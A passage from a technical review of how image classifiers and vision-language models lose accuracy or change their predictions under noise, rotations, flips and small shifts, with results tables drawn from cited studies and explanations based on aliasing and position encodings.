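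The large models of 2025 reduce the loss further. On the full ImageNet-C benchmark, ResNet-50 scores 76.7, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 40 per cent, about 37 points below its clean result. DINOv3 scores 19.6, compared with 22.7 for PEcore, a Meta model trained on images with captions, and 24.1 for DINOv2. If the 19.6 follows the same AlexNet-based formula, DINOv3's average accuracy under corruption is about 84 or 85 per cent, roughly four points below its clean 88.4. If it is a plain error rate, the loss is eight points. Either way, DINOv3 avoids most of the loss seen in ResNet-50. However, it received 512-pixel inputs and learned from vastly more images, so its design alone doesn't explain the improvement.

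It is less certain whether models have caught up with people on Gaussian noise in particular, because the score also covers 12 corruptions other than noise. The best models already match people on many of the LAION-C distortions, and DINOv3's small average loss makes it likely that they also do so on moderate noise. We can't tell from the older human experiments, because they compared people with networks much weaker than today's.

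### Does strong noise simply destroy the content?

Perhaps a classifier fails on a very noisy picture because nothing recognisable remains. The 2018 version of the ImageNet-C work describes its corruptions as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing". *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a model's internal features, excluded level 5, the most severe, because it "alters images too drastically". It found that Gaussian noise visibly lowered CLIP's accuracy from level 3 onwards.

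The objection does not hold for the ImageNet-C range as a whole. The ResNet-50 that Yin and colleagues trained with noise averaged 69.6 per cent accuracy over the five noise levels, 4.7 points below its accuracy on clean images, while the ordinary network of the same design scored 44.9 per cent. The information needed to classify most of those images must therefore have survived the noise, and the ordinary network failed to use it. Averaging neighbouring pixels shows that this information survives at coarse scales. Ignoring clipping, replacing each block of 4 by 4 pixels with its mean reduces noise of σ = 0.38 to under 0.1 and leaves a picture 56 pixels wide.

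The objection is stronger beyond that range. Clipping turns about 19 per cent of mid-grey pixels pure black or pure white at σ = 0.38, and 62 per cent at σ = 1. ViT-L/16 still classifies 10.5 per cent of images correctly at σ = 1, so at least a tenth of them hold enough information for a correct answer. It is unknown how many others do, so accuracy at the high-noise end of the curve is less useful for judging a network's weaknesses than accuracy between σ = 0.05 and σ = 0.4.

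## Why does turning an image cost so much?

Noise harms a classifier by adding false detail to the image, but turning the image can do as much harm without adding or removing anything. A quarter turn of a square image, like a flip, only moves each pixel to a new place on the same grid. The brightness values stay the same, nothing is cropped, and no empty areas need filling. Any accuracy the classifier loses therefore comes only from the new arrangement of the pixels.

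### Quarter turns and flips

Maheshwari tested a quarter turn and both flips on the same models used to test the smaller angles. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent, with results for the turns averaged over both directions.

| Change | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 78.3 | 76.6 |
| Left-right flip | 75.9 | 78.3 | 76.5 |
| 45-degree turn | 61.0 | 65.8 | 59.8 |
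| Up-down flip | 51.6 | 54.1 | 46.9 |
| Quarter turn | 49.9 | 53.4 | 46.6 |

An up-down flip costs ResNet-50 24.6 points, slightly more than Gaussian noise of σ = 0.2, even though the flip leaves every detail intact.

These results rule out blur and lost corners as the main cause. A 45-degree turn blurs the image through interpolation and can push 17 per cent of it out of the frame, but a 90-degree turn of a square image does neither. If these effects caused most of the loss, accuracy would recover between 45 and 90 degrees, but it falls by another 11 points.

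The argument depends on the pictures being square, but most ImageNet photographs are rectangular, and Maheshwari doesn't state whether they had been cropped to squares before the software turned them. Cropping before or after the turn makes almost no difference. If the software turns a photograph 500 pixels wide and 375 high by 90 degrees without changing the canvas size, the two ends of the photograph leave the frame and filler appears at the sides, but the central square of 375 by 375 pixels survives. The standard preparation then keeps only a central square with sides 224/256 of the height, or about 328 pixels, which lies inside the part that survived. The network therefore receives the same piece of the photograph, turned, in either order.

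When an image's width and height differ by an odd number of pixels, the turned pixels land halfway between grid positions and interpolation blurs them slightly. This blur can't explain a 26-point loss in accuracy. The up-down flip lowers accuracy nearly as much and needs no interpolation at any image shape, while a 5-degree turn needs interpolation almost everywhere and lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by only 0.6 points in total.

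Flipping an image left to right barely lowers accuracy, for two reasons whose effects this experiment can't separate. Dogs face left as often as they face right, so mirrored photographs look like ordinary ones. Classifiers are also usually trained on randomly cropped and mirrored images, as *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) describes for Google's vision transformer.

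A half-turn is an up-down flip followed by a left-right flip. Since the left-right flip barely affects ResNet-50, a half-turn should also lower its accuracy by about 25 points. Its accuracy at 180 degrees is probably close to its accuracy at 90.

### Why sharing weights across positions does not help with angle

For a filter w and an image I, a convolutional layer's output at position p is

(w ∗ I)(p) = Σ w(u) I(p + u),

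where u runs over the cells of the filter. The same w applies at every p, which is why the layer is equivariant to shifts. Now turn the picture by a rotation R, so that the new image is J(p) = I(R⁻¹p). Substituting this into the sum gives

(w ∗ J)(p) = Σ w(Ru) I(R⁻¹p + u).

The right-hand side is the original picture filtered with a turned copy of w. Turning the picture one way is therefore equivalent to turning every filter the other way. Unless the layer already contains the turned filters, its output on the turned picture contains values that are not in its output on the upright one.

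Turning an image can stop a simple edge detector from detecting an edge. Suppose a 3 by 3 filter has −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. At a vertical edge between a black area (0) on the left and a white one (1) on the right, its output is 3. After a quarter turn the edge is horizontal, each row under the filter has uniform brightness, and the output is 0. Sliding the filter along the edge also gives 0.

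At smaller angles the filter's output weakens gradually. Where brightness changes smoothly in one direction, the output is proportional to the cosine of the angle between that direction and the filter's. It keeps 98 per cent of its strength at 10 degrees, 91 per cent at 25 and 71 per cent at 45. This is consistent with the slow initial drop in the rotation curve, although a real network has many layers and its accuracy doesn't follow a cosine.

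Trained networks usually have edge detectors for several directions, so the first layer still responds to a rotated image, but through different filters. The problem gets worse in later layers, which combine those responses in fixed arrangements. A filter that detects an upright car might respond to a long horizontal shape with two round ones below it. When the car is rotated by 90 degrees, the long shape is vertical and the round ones are beside it, and nothing in the network links the two arrangements. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* that a network must share its filters across angles as well as positions to treat rotated patterns the way it treats shifted ones, and some special designs do this.

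An ordinary network has to learn to recognize a sideways pattern from sideways examples, which are rare in photographs. People hold cameras roughly level, and animals, furniture and vehicles stand on the ground. Random crops and left-right flips vary position, size and handedness, but they don't change which way is up.

Vision transformers have the same gap for a different reason. A quarter turn moves each patch to a new place and rotates the picture inside it. Attention by itself ignores the order of the patches, but the network also uses a position encoding, a list of numbers that marks where each patch lies, and processes the contents of each patch with fixed weights, and neither the encoding nor the weights rotate with the image.

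Despite the upright bias, ResNet-50 classifies half of turned pictures correctly, partly because some objects, such as oranges, look much the same at any angle.

### Random angles and worst angles

An average over many images can hide how unstable the result is for each one. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured both the average and the instability for individual images. They tested ordinarily trained networks: a small convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They allowed turns of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to roughly 10 per cent of the image size in each direction (3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 on ImageNet images of 299 by 299 pixels). They filled the empty areas this left with black.

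For the random tests, they drew one setting at random for each image. For the worst-case tests, they tried 31 angles, 25 shifts, or all 775 combinations of the two, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly every time.

| Accuracy (%) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| Random turn | 95.7 | 75.4 | 67.9 |
| Worst turn | 71.0 | 24.7 | 45.0 |
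| Random shift | 98.6 | 88.5 | 73.2 |
| Worst shift | 89.8 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| Random turn and shift | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Worst turn and shift | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

Turning an image lowers accuracy more than shifting it on all three datasets, whether the change is random or the worst case. On CIFAR-10, a random turn lowers accuracy by 17 points and a random shift by 4. Combining the two lowers it by 32 points, which is more than the 21 points their separate effects add up to.

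Random rotation lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 8.1 points, more than Maheshwari's results would suggest. Averaging Maheshwari's rotation curve over all angles up to 30 degrees gives a loss of about 3.6 points for the same type of network. The difference may come from what fills the corners of the rotated image. Engstrom and colleagues filled them with black, but if Maheshwari rotated the photographs before cropping them, parts of the original photograph filled most of the corners. The fill clearly affects accuracy, which dropped significantly when Engstrom and colleagues trained with black borders and tested with mirrored ones, or the other way round.

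The gap between accuracy at random angles and at the worst angle shows that most images that fail at one angle are classified correctly at others within a modest range. On ImageNet, 55 per cent of the images fail at one or more of the 31 angles. Accuracy at a random angle is still 67.9 per cent, so those same images must be classified correctly at about 42 per cent of angles on average. On CIFAR-10, three quarters of the images fail at some angle within 30 degrees, but they are still classified correctly about two thirds of the time.

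Engstrom and colleagues plotted the results for 50 random ImageNet photographs and found that the angles causing errors form scattered groups, with correct answers in between. A classifier can misclassify a photograph at a slight tilt and classify it correctly at a steeper one. The severity curve is smooth because it averages over thousands of photographs, and the bad angles differ between them.

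Many images switch back to a correct answer as the rotation angle changes, so the slope of a rotation curve shows only the difference between new failures and recoveries, not the number of images reaching their failure point.

Further evidence of this jaggedness comes from using calculus to search for bad settings. Starting from a random turn and shift, the researchers adjusted both in small steps, each in the direction that most increased the network's loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. After 200 steps, ImageNet accuracy was 63.1 per cent, almost the same as the 63.4 per cent for a single random setting. Drawing ten random settings and keeping the worst lowered it to 47.8 per cent. If the loss changed smoothly with the settings, the steps would have led steadily to a bad setting, but they usually stopped at a small nearby peak in the loss.

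### A black canvas around the picture

Engstrom and colleagues also tested whether accuracy fell because parts of the picture left the frame. They padded each image with black so that turning or shifting it cut nothing off, and trained new networks on the padded images.

On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under the worst shift from 66.2 to 83.4 per cent, which suggests that missing content had caused much of the earlier loss. Accuracy under the worst rotation fell from 24.7 to 12.4 per cent, so keeping the corners did not make the network more tolerant of rotation.

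The ImageNet result supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. A random turn and shift lowered accuracy from 73.6 to 46.6 per cent, a loss of 27 points compared with less than 13 without the canvas. However, accuracy under the worst shift also fell, from 60.4 to 28.0 per cent, even though a shift on the canvas removes none of the image. This is probably because the photographs always sat in the same place on the canvas during training, so a displaced black border was unfamiliar. The canvas prevents cropping but introduces this difference, so the extra loss on ImageNet doesn't isolate the effect of rotation. The quarter turn is better evidence there because it needs no border.

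### Do other position encodings help?

A transformer's position encoding is tied to upright pictures, so changing the encoding might make the network more tolerant of turns. In *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations*, Santomauro, Portinale and Leonardi (2026) compared two versions of a small vision transformer. One learned a separate list of numbers for each position, as is standard. The other computed its encoding from how similar the patches are to one another. They trained both only on upright pictures, then tested them on pictures turned by increasing angles.

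| Task | Angle | Learned encoding | Similarity encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of an arrow | 5° | 98.0 | 99.5 |
| | 25° | 33.5 | 82.5 |
| Printed digits | 15° | 66.3 | 86.2 |
| | 90° | 3.0 | 18.7 |
| Simple shapes | 15° | 76.8 | 97.3 |
| | 45° | 69.8 | 63.5 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 15° | 58.2 | 64.6 |
| | 30° | 32.8 | 23.8 |

The similarity encoding is clearly better at small angles, sometimes by 20 points or more, but on shapes and clothing the other version does better at larger angles. Neither is close to invariant to rotation, and on the digits both are nearly useless at 90 degrees.

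Santomauro and colleagues also prove that a small rotation changes the similarity encoding at most in proportion to the angle. But the proof rotates the lists of numbers that represent the patches, each in its own abstract space, whereas turning a photograph moves the patches and changes what each one contains. The experiments therefore support the encoding at small angles better than the theorem does.

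Both versions lose accuracy far faster than ViT-B/16 does on ImageNet, where a 25-degree turn lowers accuracy by about 7 points. The small networks learned only from upright, centred drawings or product pictures. ImageNet photographs vary more in viewpoint and pose, which probably helps a network tolerate some tilt.

### Conflicting results for state-space models

Vision state-space models are a newer alternative to transformers. They process image patches in sequence while updating a running summary, which takes less computation than comparing every patch with every other. The best-known design is Mamba, which VMamba adapts to images by processing the patches along four paths.

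A turn should also disturb such a model by changing the distances between patches in its sequence. If the model reads a 14 by 14 grid row by row, two patches side by side are neighbours in the sequence. After a quarter turn, one lies above the other and they are 14 steps apart. Zhao and colleagues report significant accuracy losses for VMamba on rotated images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

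Two other experiments found very small losses. In *Partial Ring Scan*, Hsieh, Peng and colleagues (2026) turned ImageNet pictures by 30 and 60 degrees and tested 15 existing state-space models. The models lost between 0.9 and 2.1 points of accuracy. VMamba fell from 82.6 per cent to 80.7 at 30 degrees and 80.6 at 60. In *Vision Non-Causal Trapezoidal Mamba*, Ramachandran, Parikh and colleagues (2026) tested flips, a quarter turn and a half-turn. VMamba lost 1.6 points on average, and their own model, which doesn't read the patches in order, lost 0.3. By the same calculation, ResNet-50 would lose about 19 points, assuming that a half-turn lowers its accuracy as much as an up-down flip does.

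These small losses are hard to believe. ConvNeXt-B, by comparison, loses an average of 8.4 points at angles of only 15 to 45 degrees. Nothing in VMamba's design makes it insensitive to rotated patches, and no standard training recipe includes upside-down photographs. The pattern across angles is also odd, because six of the 15 models scored higher at 60 degrees than at 30.

Hsieh and colleagues designed their own model, which groups patches into rings around the centre. Rotating the picture keeps each patch in its ring, so the order in which the model reads the patches barely changes, although the contents of each patch still turn. The model scored 84.5 per cent on upright pictures and 84.4 per cent at 60 degrees. Until someone tests these models and ordinary ones with the same code, the results are weak evidence that state-space models avoid upright bias.

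### Vision-language models and turned photographs

Large vision-language models can name the main object in a pair of photographs when one is upright and the other is turned, at least when the choice is easy. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, pairs of pictures in which the first was upright and the second was turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Asked to pick the main object from seven options, all six scored 100 per cent on photographs. A model could answer from the upright picture and ignore the other, so the test is weak evidence of how well it would name a turned object shown alone.

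Judging the rotation itself was harder. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* tested whether models could tell if rotating one photograph could produce another. GPT-5.2 answered 99.5 per cent of cases correctly and Gemini-2.5-Pro 92.7 per cent. Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller open model, scored 50.3 per cent because it answered "no" to nearly everything. GPT-5.2's score fell to 75.6 per cent on handwritten characters from 50 scripts, many of them rare.

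Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *RotBench*, asked models to identify the orientation of a single photograph from four choices. They first removed pictures whose orientation was unclear, such as tabletops seen from above. The results on their 50-image set, in per cent correct with turns measured anticlockwise, were:

| | Upright | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
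| GPT-5 | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 |
| o3 | 100 | 45 | 70 | 48 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95 | 57 | 3 | 15 |

GPT-5's scores for the two sideways positions average exactly 50 per cent, the score expected from a model that detects that a photograph is on its side but picks the direction at random. Niu and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4o, which labelled about half of the photographs turned one way as turned the other. They attribute the near-perfect scores on upright pictures to training data in which most images are upright, which makes "upright" the default answer.

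Mirroring may contribute to the confusion. Training a classifier with random left-right flips encourages it to learn features that ignore mirroring. The mirror image of a photograph turned clockwise is a mirrored photograph turned anticlockwise, so these features carry little information about the direction of a turn. It is unclear whether this happened in the tested models, because not all of their makers train the image-reading part this way.

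Niu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 other photographs. Its accuracy on upside-down pictures rose to about 80 per cent, but whenever it improved on one sideways position, it got worse on the other. A simpler method worked better for GPT-4o. They turned each picture by all four angles, asked the model how each version was turned, subtracted the known turn from each answer and took a majority vote. Accuracy reached at least 80 per cent in every position, but the method needed four times the computation. The vote works because two of the four versions are always upright or upside down, the positions GPT-4o recognises best.

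These experiments test models from 2025, and GPT-5.2's result on photographs suggests that the strongest models were already improving. But upright bias still affects other recent systems. *Which Way Is Up?* (2026) tests five models that estimate camera positions from several photographs of a scene. It places each whole photograph on a white square, so turning it cuts nothing off, and finds that sideways photographs make the estimates less accurate.

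Such photographs can reach a model by accident. Cameras often store a picture sideways with a tag that viewing software uses to display it upright. Four of the five models received the stored pixels without that correction, so a user could see an upright picture while the model processed a sideways one.

### When orientation carries meaning

Full invariance to rotation would sometimes be a defect. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a classifier that gave the same answer at every angle could not tell them apart. If the two shapes matched exactly and each digit were equally common, it would get at most half of the 6s and 9s right, and its accuracy on all ten digits could not exceed 90 per cent. The problem is even clearer when the task is to label an arrow's direction, because turning the arrow changes the correct label.

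Orientation also helps classification when it doesn't define the class. In a landscape, a pale blue area at the top is probably sky and one at the bottom is probably water. A network that uses this pattern can classify upright photographs more accurately, but it makes errors on rotated ones. Santomauro and colleagues argue on similar grounds that a network's response should change gradually with small rotations instead of staying exactly the same.

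This objection applies much less to the losses measured on ImageNet, where rotating an image rarely changes which of the 1,000 classes it belongs to. It also doesn't explain errors at small angles. A 6 tilted by 30 degrees is still plainly a 6, yet for more than a quarter of digits, some rotation of 30 degrees or less makes the MNIST network fail.

Equivariant features let a network recognise a turned object without losing its orientation, because one part of the network can use them to name the object and another to determine its angle. Zhao and colleagues point out that a network can always get an invariant answer from equivariant features by discarding the angle, but it can't recover the angle from features that have lost it.

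## Why do shifts and changes of size still alter predictions?

Convolutional layers are equivariant to shifts but not to rotations, and standard training adds shifted and resized crops. Shifts should therefore be easy to handle, and on average they are. Moving the picture by 5 per cent of the frame lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by only 0.4 points. Individual predictions are much less stable. Moving the frame by one pixel, a change nobody would notice, alters the class ResNet-50 picks for about one photograph in eighteen.

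### Steady accuracy, unsteady answers

Consistency is the probability that a prediction stays the same after a small random transformation, whether or not it is correct. It can fall without changing accuracy if newly correct predictions offset the new errors. Tiny shifts should produce this balance. An image shifted by one pixel is as typical as the original, and shifting it back is also a one-pixel shift, so neither version should be easier to classify on average. A large shift pushes content out of the frame, which causes more new errors than newly correct predictions.

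Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, counted these changes for six pretrained networks on 1,000 ImageNet images. They used four protocols:

- Cut a random square from the photograph, resize it to the network's input size, then move the square by one pixel diagonally and repeat.
- Shrink the photograph until its short side measures 100 pixels, place it at a random spot on a black 224-pixel canvas, and move it by one pixel.
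- Do the same, but fill the canvas with colours continued from the edge of the picture instead of black.
- Keep the small picture where it is and change its size by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101.

The table gives the percentage of predictions that changed under the first two protocols. Keras is another software library, with its own trained weights for the same designs.

| Network | Moved crop | Moved picture on black |
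|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, PyTorch | 6.1 | 20 |
| ResNet-50, Keras | 14 | 29 |
| VGG16, PyTorch | 6.2 | 18 |
| VGG16, Keras | 5 | 11 |
| DenseNet-121, PyTorch | 6.8 | 19 |

The highest flip rates approach 30 per cent, even without the search for damaging shifts that Engstrom and colleagues used in their worst-case tests. On moved crops, one version of ResNet-50 changes its prediction more than twice as often as the other, so the design alone doesn't determine how often predictions flip. Near-ties between two classes can't explain all the flips, because the probability that PyTorch's ResNet-50 assigned to its top class changed by 8.6 percentage points on average on the black canvas.

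### How subsampling breaks the invariance

According to the usual argument for invariance, shifting a picture of a dog should not change ResNet-50's final scores. Suppose one feature detector responds to dogs' noses. Because its layer is equivariant to shifts, the detector's whole pattern of responses moves with the picture. Global average pooling then replaces each detector's grid of responses with their average, which does not depend on their order.

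This works only if the network computes a response at every position, and practical networks skip most positions to save computation. A layer with a stride of two keeps every second position in each direction, which leaves a quarter of the positions. ResNet-50 does this five times and reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a 7 by 7 grid.

A layer that skips positions can lose a feature when the image shifts. Suppose a detector runs along a single row of pixels, giving 1 when it is centred exactly on the nose and 0 otherwise, and the layer keeps only the responses at even positions. With the nose at position 6, the kept responses add up to 1. Shifting the picture by one pixel puts the nose at position 7, which the layer skips, so the sum falls to 0.

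A detector with a broader response avoids the problem. For example, a detector might give ½ at the nose and ¼ at the position on either side. If the nose is at position 6, the only nonzero response at an even position is the ½ at 6. If the nose is at 7, the responses at 6 and 8 are ¼ each, so the sum over even positions is ½ in both cases.

The sampling theorem of Shannon and Nyquist gives the general condition. If a layer keeps every s-th position, the kept values determine all the skipped ones provided that the responses contain no wave repeating in fewer than 2s pixels. In that case

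r(x) = Σ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ),

where the xᵢ are the kept positions and B is a fixed interpolation curve. Azulay and Weiss add up both sides over all x and get

Σ r(x) = K Σ r(xᵢ),

where K is a constant. Shifting the picture leaves the left side unchanged, so it must leave the pooled sum on the right unchanged too. When the responses do contain faster waves, subsampling turns them into false slow ones. Engineers call this aliasing, and it is also what makes wheels in films appear to spin backwards.

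A network that does not meet the condition is exactly invariant only to shifts by a multiple of its combined stride, and only away from the borders. ResNet-50 has a combined stride of 32 pixels in each direction, so one in 1,024 whole-pixel shifts qualifies.

Two experiments by Azulay and Weiss link these changes in prediction to subsampling. In the first, they trained separate classifiers on the intermediate layers of three networks. A one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5 per cent of the predictions based on early layers, and the rate rose with depth as the strides accumulated. In the second, they trained a small network without subsampling on CIFAR-10. Its predictions never changed when the picture moved, even for shrunken pictures on a black background, which were not in its training data. Its accuracy of about 80 per cent was similar to that of a comparable network with subsampling. Removing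 subsampling would take far too much computation for ImageNet-sized pictures.

### Blurring before subsampling

Signal engineers blur a signal before they subsample it, which removes the frequencies that would cause aliasing. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) added this step to existing networks. In max pooling, for example, the modified network finds the largest value in each window, blurs the results, and then keeps only every second one.

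Zhang's example uses the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Taking the larger value of each successive pair gives 0, 1, 0, 1, with an average of ½. Shifting the row by one position before pairing gives 1, 1, 1, 1, with an average of 1. Zhang's alternative takes the larger value of every overlapping pair, blurs the result with weights ¼, ½, ¼, and then keeps every second value. The original row then gives ½, 1, ½, 1, and the shifted row gives ¾, ¾, ¾, ¾. The individual values still differ, but both averages are ¾, so global average pooling would remove the difference.

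On ImageNet, the gains for ResNet-50 were small. Three blurs of increasing width raised the consistency of predictions between two random shifts by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for doubling the number of layers. Accuracy on ordinary images also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, although one might expect blurring to discard useful detail. Zhang left the first strided layer of ResNet-50 unblurred because running it at full resolution would have taken too much computation, so some aliasing remained.

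Azulay and Weiss tested the blurred networks under their own protocols and found that shifting a small picture on a black background by one pixel still changed about 15 per cent of predictions. They attribute this to the nonlinear steps, in which a unit outputs zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. Their example takes a row of zeros containing a single 1, blurs it with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keeps every second value. Depending on where the 1 was, the kept values are 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0. Both rows add up to 8, so after the blur the total no longer depends on the position of the 1. A unit that passes only values above 5 then turns the first row into zeros but keeps the 6 in the second. This creates a new sharp response on the coarser grid, and the total depends on position again.

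Another remedy is to choose which positions to keep by the strength of their responses. In the nose example, the layer would keep the odd positions whenever they held the stronger responses, so the kept values would move with the picture. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) reports that this makes predictions 100 per cent consistent under shifts, even before the network has been trained. That guarantee covers whole-pixel shifts in which pixels leaving one edge re-enter at the other, which doesn't happen when a camera moves.

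### Borders and large shifts

A network can also learn an object's absolute position from the border of the image. When a 3 by 3 filter reaches the edge, part of it extends past the image, and the software usually fills that area with zeros. The zeros create an artificial edge that later layers can respond to, so their output can depend indirectly on how far an object is from the border. *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers* (Mannes, 2026) cites earlier evidence that convolutional networks learn a substantial amount about position from this padding.

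Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, tested how much of a network's invariance to large shifts comes from its design and how much from training. They trained networks to recognise small pictures of digits, clothes or objects at the left edge of a black canvas, then moved the same pictures to other positions. Among networks that started from random weights, AlexNet and VGG16 did no better than guessing at the new positions, and only DenseNet-121 did well on most of the picture sets. ResNet-50 failed despite its global average pooling. Its accuracy across the canvas formed a checkerboard, which suggests that its strides were the cause. Networks pretrained on ImageNet did better in every case, which Biscione and Bowers attribute to the random crops in that training.

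They also tried a padding change proposed by Osman Semih Kayhan and Jan van Gemert, who widened the padding from one pixel to two so that every weight of a filter passes over every pixel. In VGG16 this helped slightly with large shifts, but training on ImageNet helped much more. The flat start of the translation curve therefore seems to come more from training than from convolution.

Older designs such as VGG16 have a further weakness because their last layers give each position in the final grid its own weights, so a feature that moves is multiplied by different weights. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) replaced those layers in VGG16 with global average pooling and tested the modified network on 160 ImageNet classes. They shifted pictures by up to 50 pixels and filled the gap by tiling the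 picture, so no content left the frame.

Shifting the pictures lowered the original network's accuracy by 9 points on average, the simplest modified version's by 6, and that of a version with pooling after several layers by only 5. Adding each modified version's loss back to its average accuracy gives about 72 per cent on unshifted pictures for the simplest version and about 69 for the pooling version, against 73 for the original, so the simplest version offers the better trade-off.

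Global pooling didn't remove the effect of the strides. In a small test on MNIST, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found that accuracy rose and fell regularly as the digit moved. Accuracy peaked at shifts of 2, 4 and 6 pixels with two-pixel pooling windows, and at multiples of three pixels with three-pixel windows.

### One-pixel shifts in newer models

Larger models and much larger training sets have reduced the problem but not ended it. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) resized ImageNet photographs to 256 pixels, cut out a 224-pixel square, and moved it so that one column of pixels disappeared on one side and a new one appeared on the other, as when a camera turns slightly. They used only photographs in which the object stayed fully visible in every crop.

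The table gives the percentage of predictions that stayed the same under a random shift and under the most disruptive shift of the same size, chosen by an adversary. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, and AFC is a convolutional network built to ignore wrap-around shifts.

| Model | Random, 1 pixel | Worst, 1 pixel | Random, 9 pixels | Worst, 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5 | 86.5 | 91.6 | 69.8 |
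| OpenCLIP | 94.4 | 85.4 | 90.5 | 65.3 |
| DINOv2 | 97.6 | 93.5 | 95.9 | 84.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.9 | 94.4 | 96.3 | 85.7 |
| AFC | 99.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 | 87.7 |

ResNet-50's 94.5 per cent agrees well with the 6.1 per cent of changed predictions that Azulay and Weiss found for moved crops.

The two one-pixel columns also show that the flips are concentrated in a minority of photographs. A random shift changes 5.5 per cent of ResNet-50's predictions, while 13.5 per cent change under at least one allowed shift. These vulnerable photographs must therefore flip, on average, under about two fifths of the allowed shifts. DINOv2 has about half as many vulnerable photographs, but they flip almost as readily. Vulnerable photographs sit so close to a boundary between classes that almost any disturbance might change their predicted class.

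Models with more consistent predictions are not always more accurate. AFC is the most consistent model in the table, but it classifies 74.9 per cent of images correctly, compared with 84.1 per cent for DINOv2 and 76.7 per cent for ResNet-50.

A model's internal features are less stable than the class it predicts. Shifman and Weiss used each model's features to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class. With DINOv2, the match stayed the same 85 per cent of the time after a random one-pixel shift, but only 62 per cent of the time after the worst shift. This is a strict test, because many pictures of one class are nearly equally similar and a tiny change can reorder them. The instability matters mainly for systems that use the features directly, such as image search.

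One remedy needs no retraining. A fixed formula scores every smaller crop of the image, and the classifier receives only the highest-scoring one. If the camera moves by a pixel, that crop is usually still in the frame, so the classifier receives exactly the same pixels. The formula doesn't have to find the object, and even a random filter works. For DINOv2, this method raised the share of predictions that stay the same under the worst one-pixel shift from 93.5 to 98.7 per cent, but lowered accuracy by about one and a half points.

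### Patches and position encodings

Vision transformers have few subsampling layers, but they subsample severely when they cut the image into patches. This step is a convolution with a stride of 16. If the picture moves by 16 pixels, the contents of each patch move exactly one place along the grid, but if it moves by one pixel, the contents of every patch change. Position encoding also gives a patch a new position label when it moves to a new place. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out in *Alias-Free ViT* that encodings based on relative distances fix the labelling problem but not the changes in patch contents.

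They rebuilt XCiT, a transformer that begins with a few convolutional layers, to remove both difficulties. Their version filters out high frequencies before each subsampling step. For the nonlinear steps, which simple blurring could not handle, it moves to a finer grid before each one and filters afterwards. It has no position encoding. Its attention compares feature channels by multiplying their values position by position and adding up the products, a sum that stays the same when both channels shift together.

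They compared it with the standard model and with one that uses adaptive subsampling, following Chaman and Dokmanić. All figures are percentages, and pixels shifted off one edge of the image reappear at the opposite edge.

| XCiT-Small | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 |
| Adaptive subsampling | 81.3 | 100.0 | 94.0 |
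| Alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 |

The alias-free version loses almost no accuracy, but training it took 487 hours on eight graphics processors instead of 69. When the crops shifted as they would with a moving camera, its predictions were still more stable than those of the other transformers Michaeli and Soudry tested, though no longer close to perfectly stable. The plain vision transformer was the least stable in that test.

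Large models can retain a lot of information about absolute position. *What DINO saw* fits a linear formula that predicts each patch's coordinates from its features, using microscope images with no natural top or bottom. The formula explains 86 per cent of the variation in position for a small DINOv2 model and 97 per cent for a small DINOv3 model, even though DINOv3 uses a relative encoding, but only 7 per cent for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. Replacing DINOv2's position encoding with one that only weakens attention between distant patches removed nearly all of this information, and the model still labelled regions of ordinary photographs about as well.

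A classifier can learn to ignore position information in its features, so that information need not change the predicted class. The supervised transformer in that comparison retains almost no linearly decodable information about position, yet plain transformers are still among the least stable models under small shifts. The larger cause is probably that a shift changes what each patch contains.

Removing position encodings may make models less robust to compression. Mannes trained small vision transformers with and without them on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on heavily compressed JPEG images. Models with a learned encoding lost about 43 per cent of their accuracy, while those without any lost about 66 per cent. Position information seems to help when fine detail is damaged. XCiT may avoid this problem because it has convolutional layers throughout. Michaeli and Soudry found that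 removing the encoding from a smaller version of XCiT raised accuracy on clean images from 70.4 to 70.7 per cent, but they didn't test compression.

### Unusual pictures flip more often

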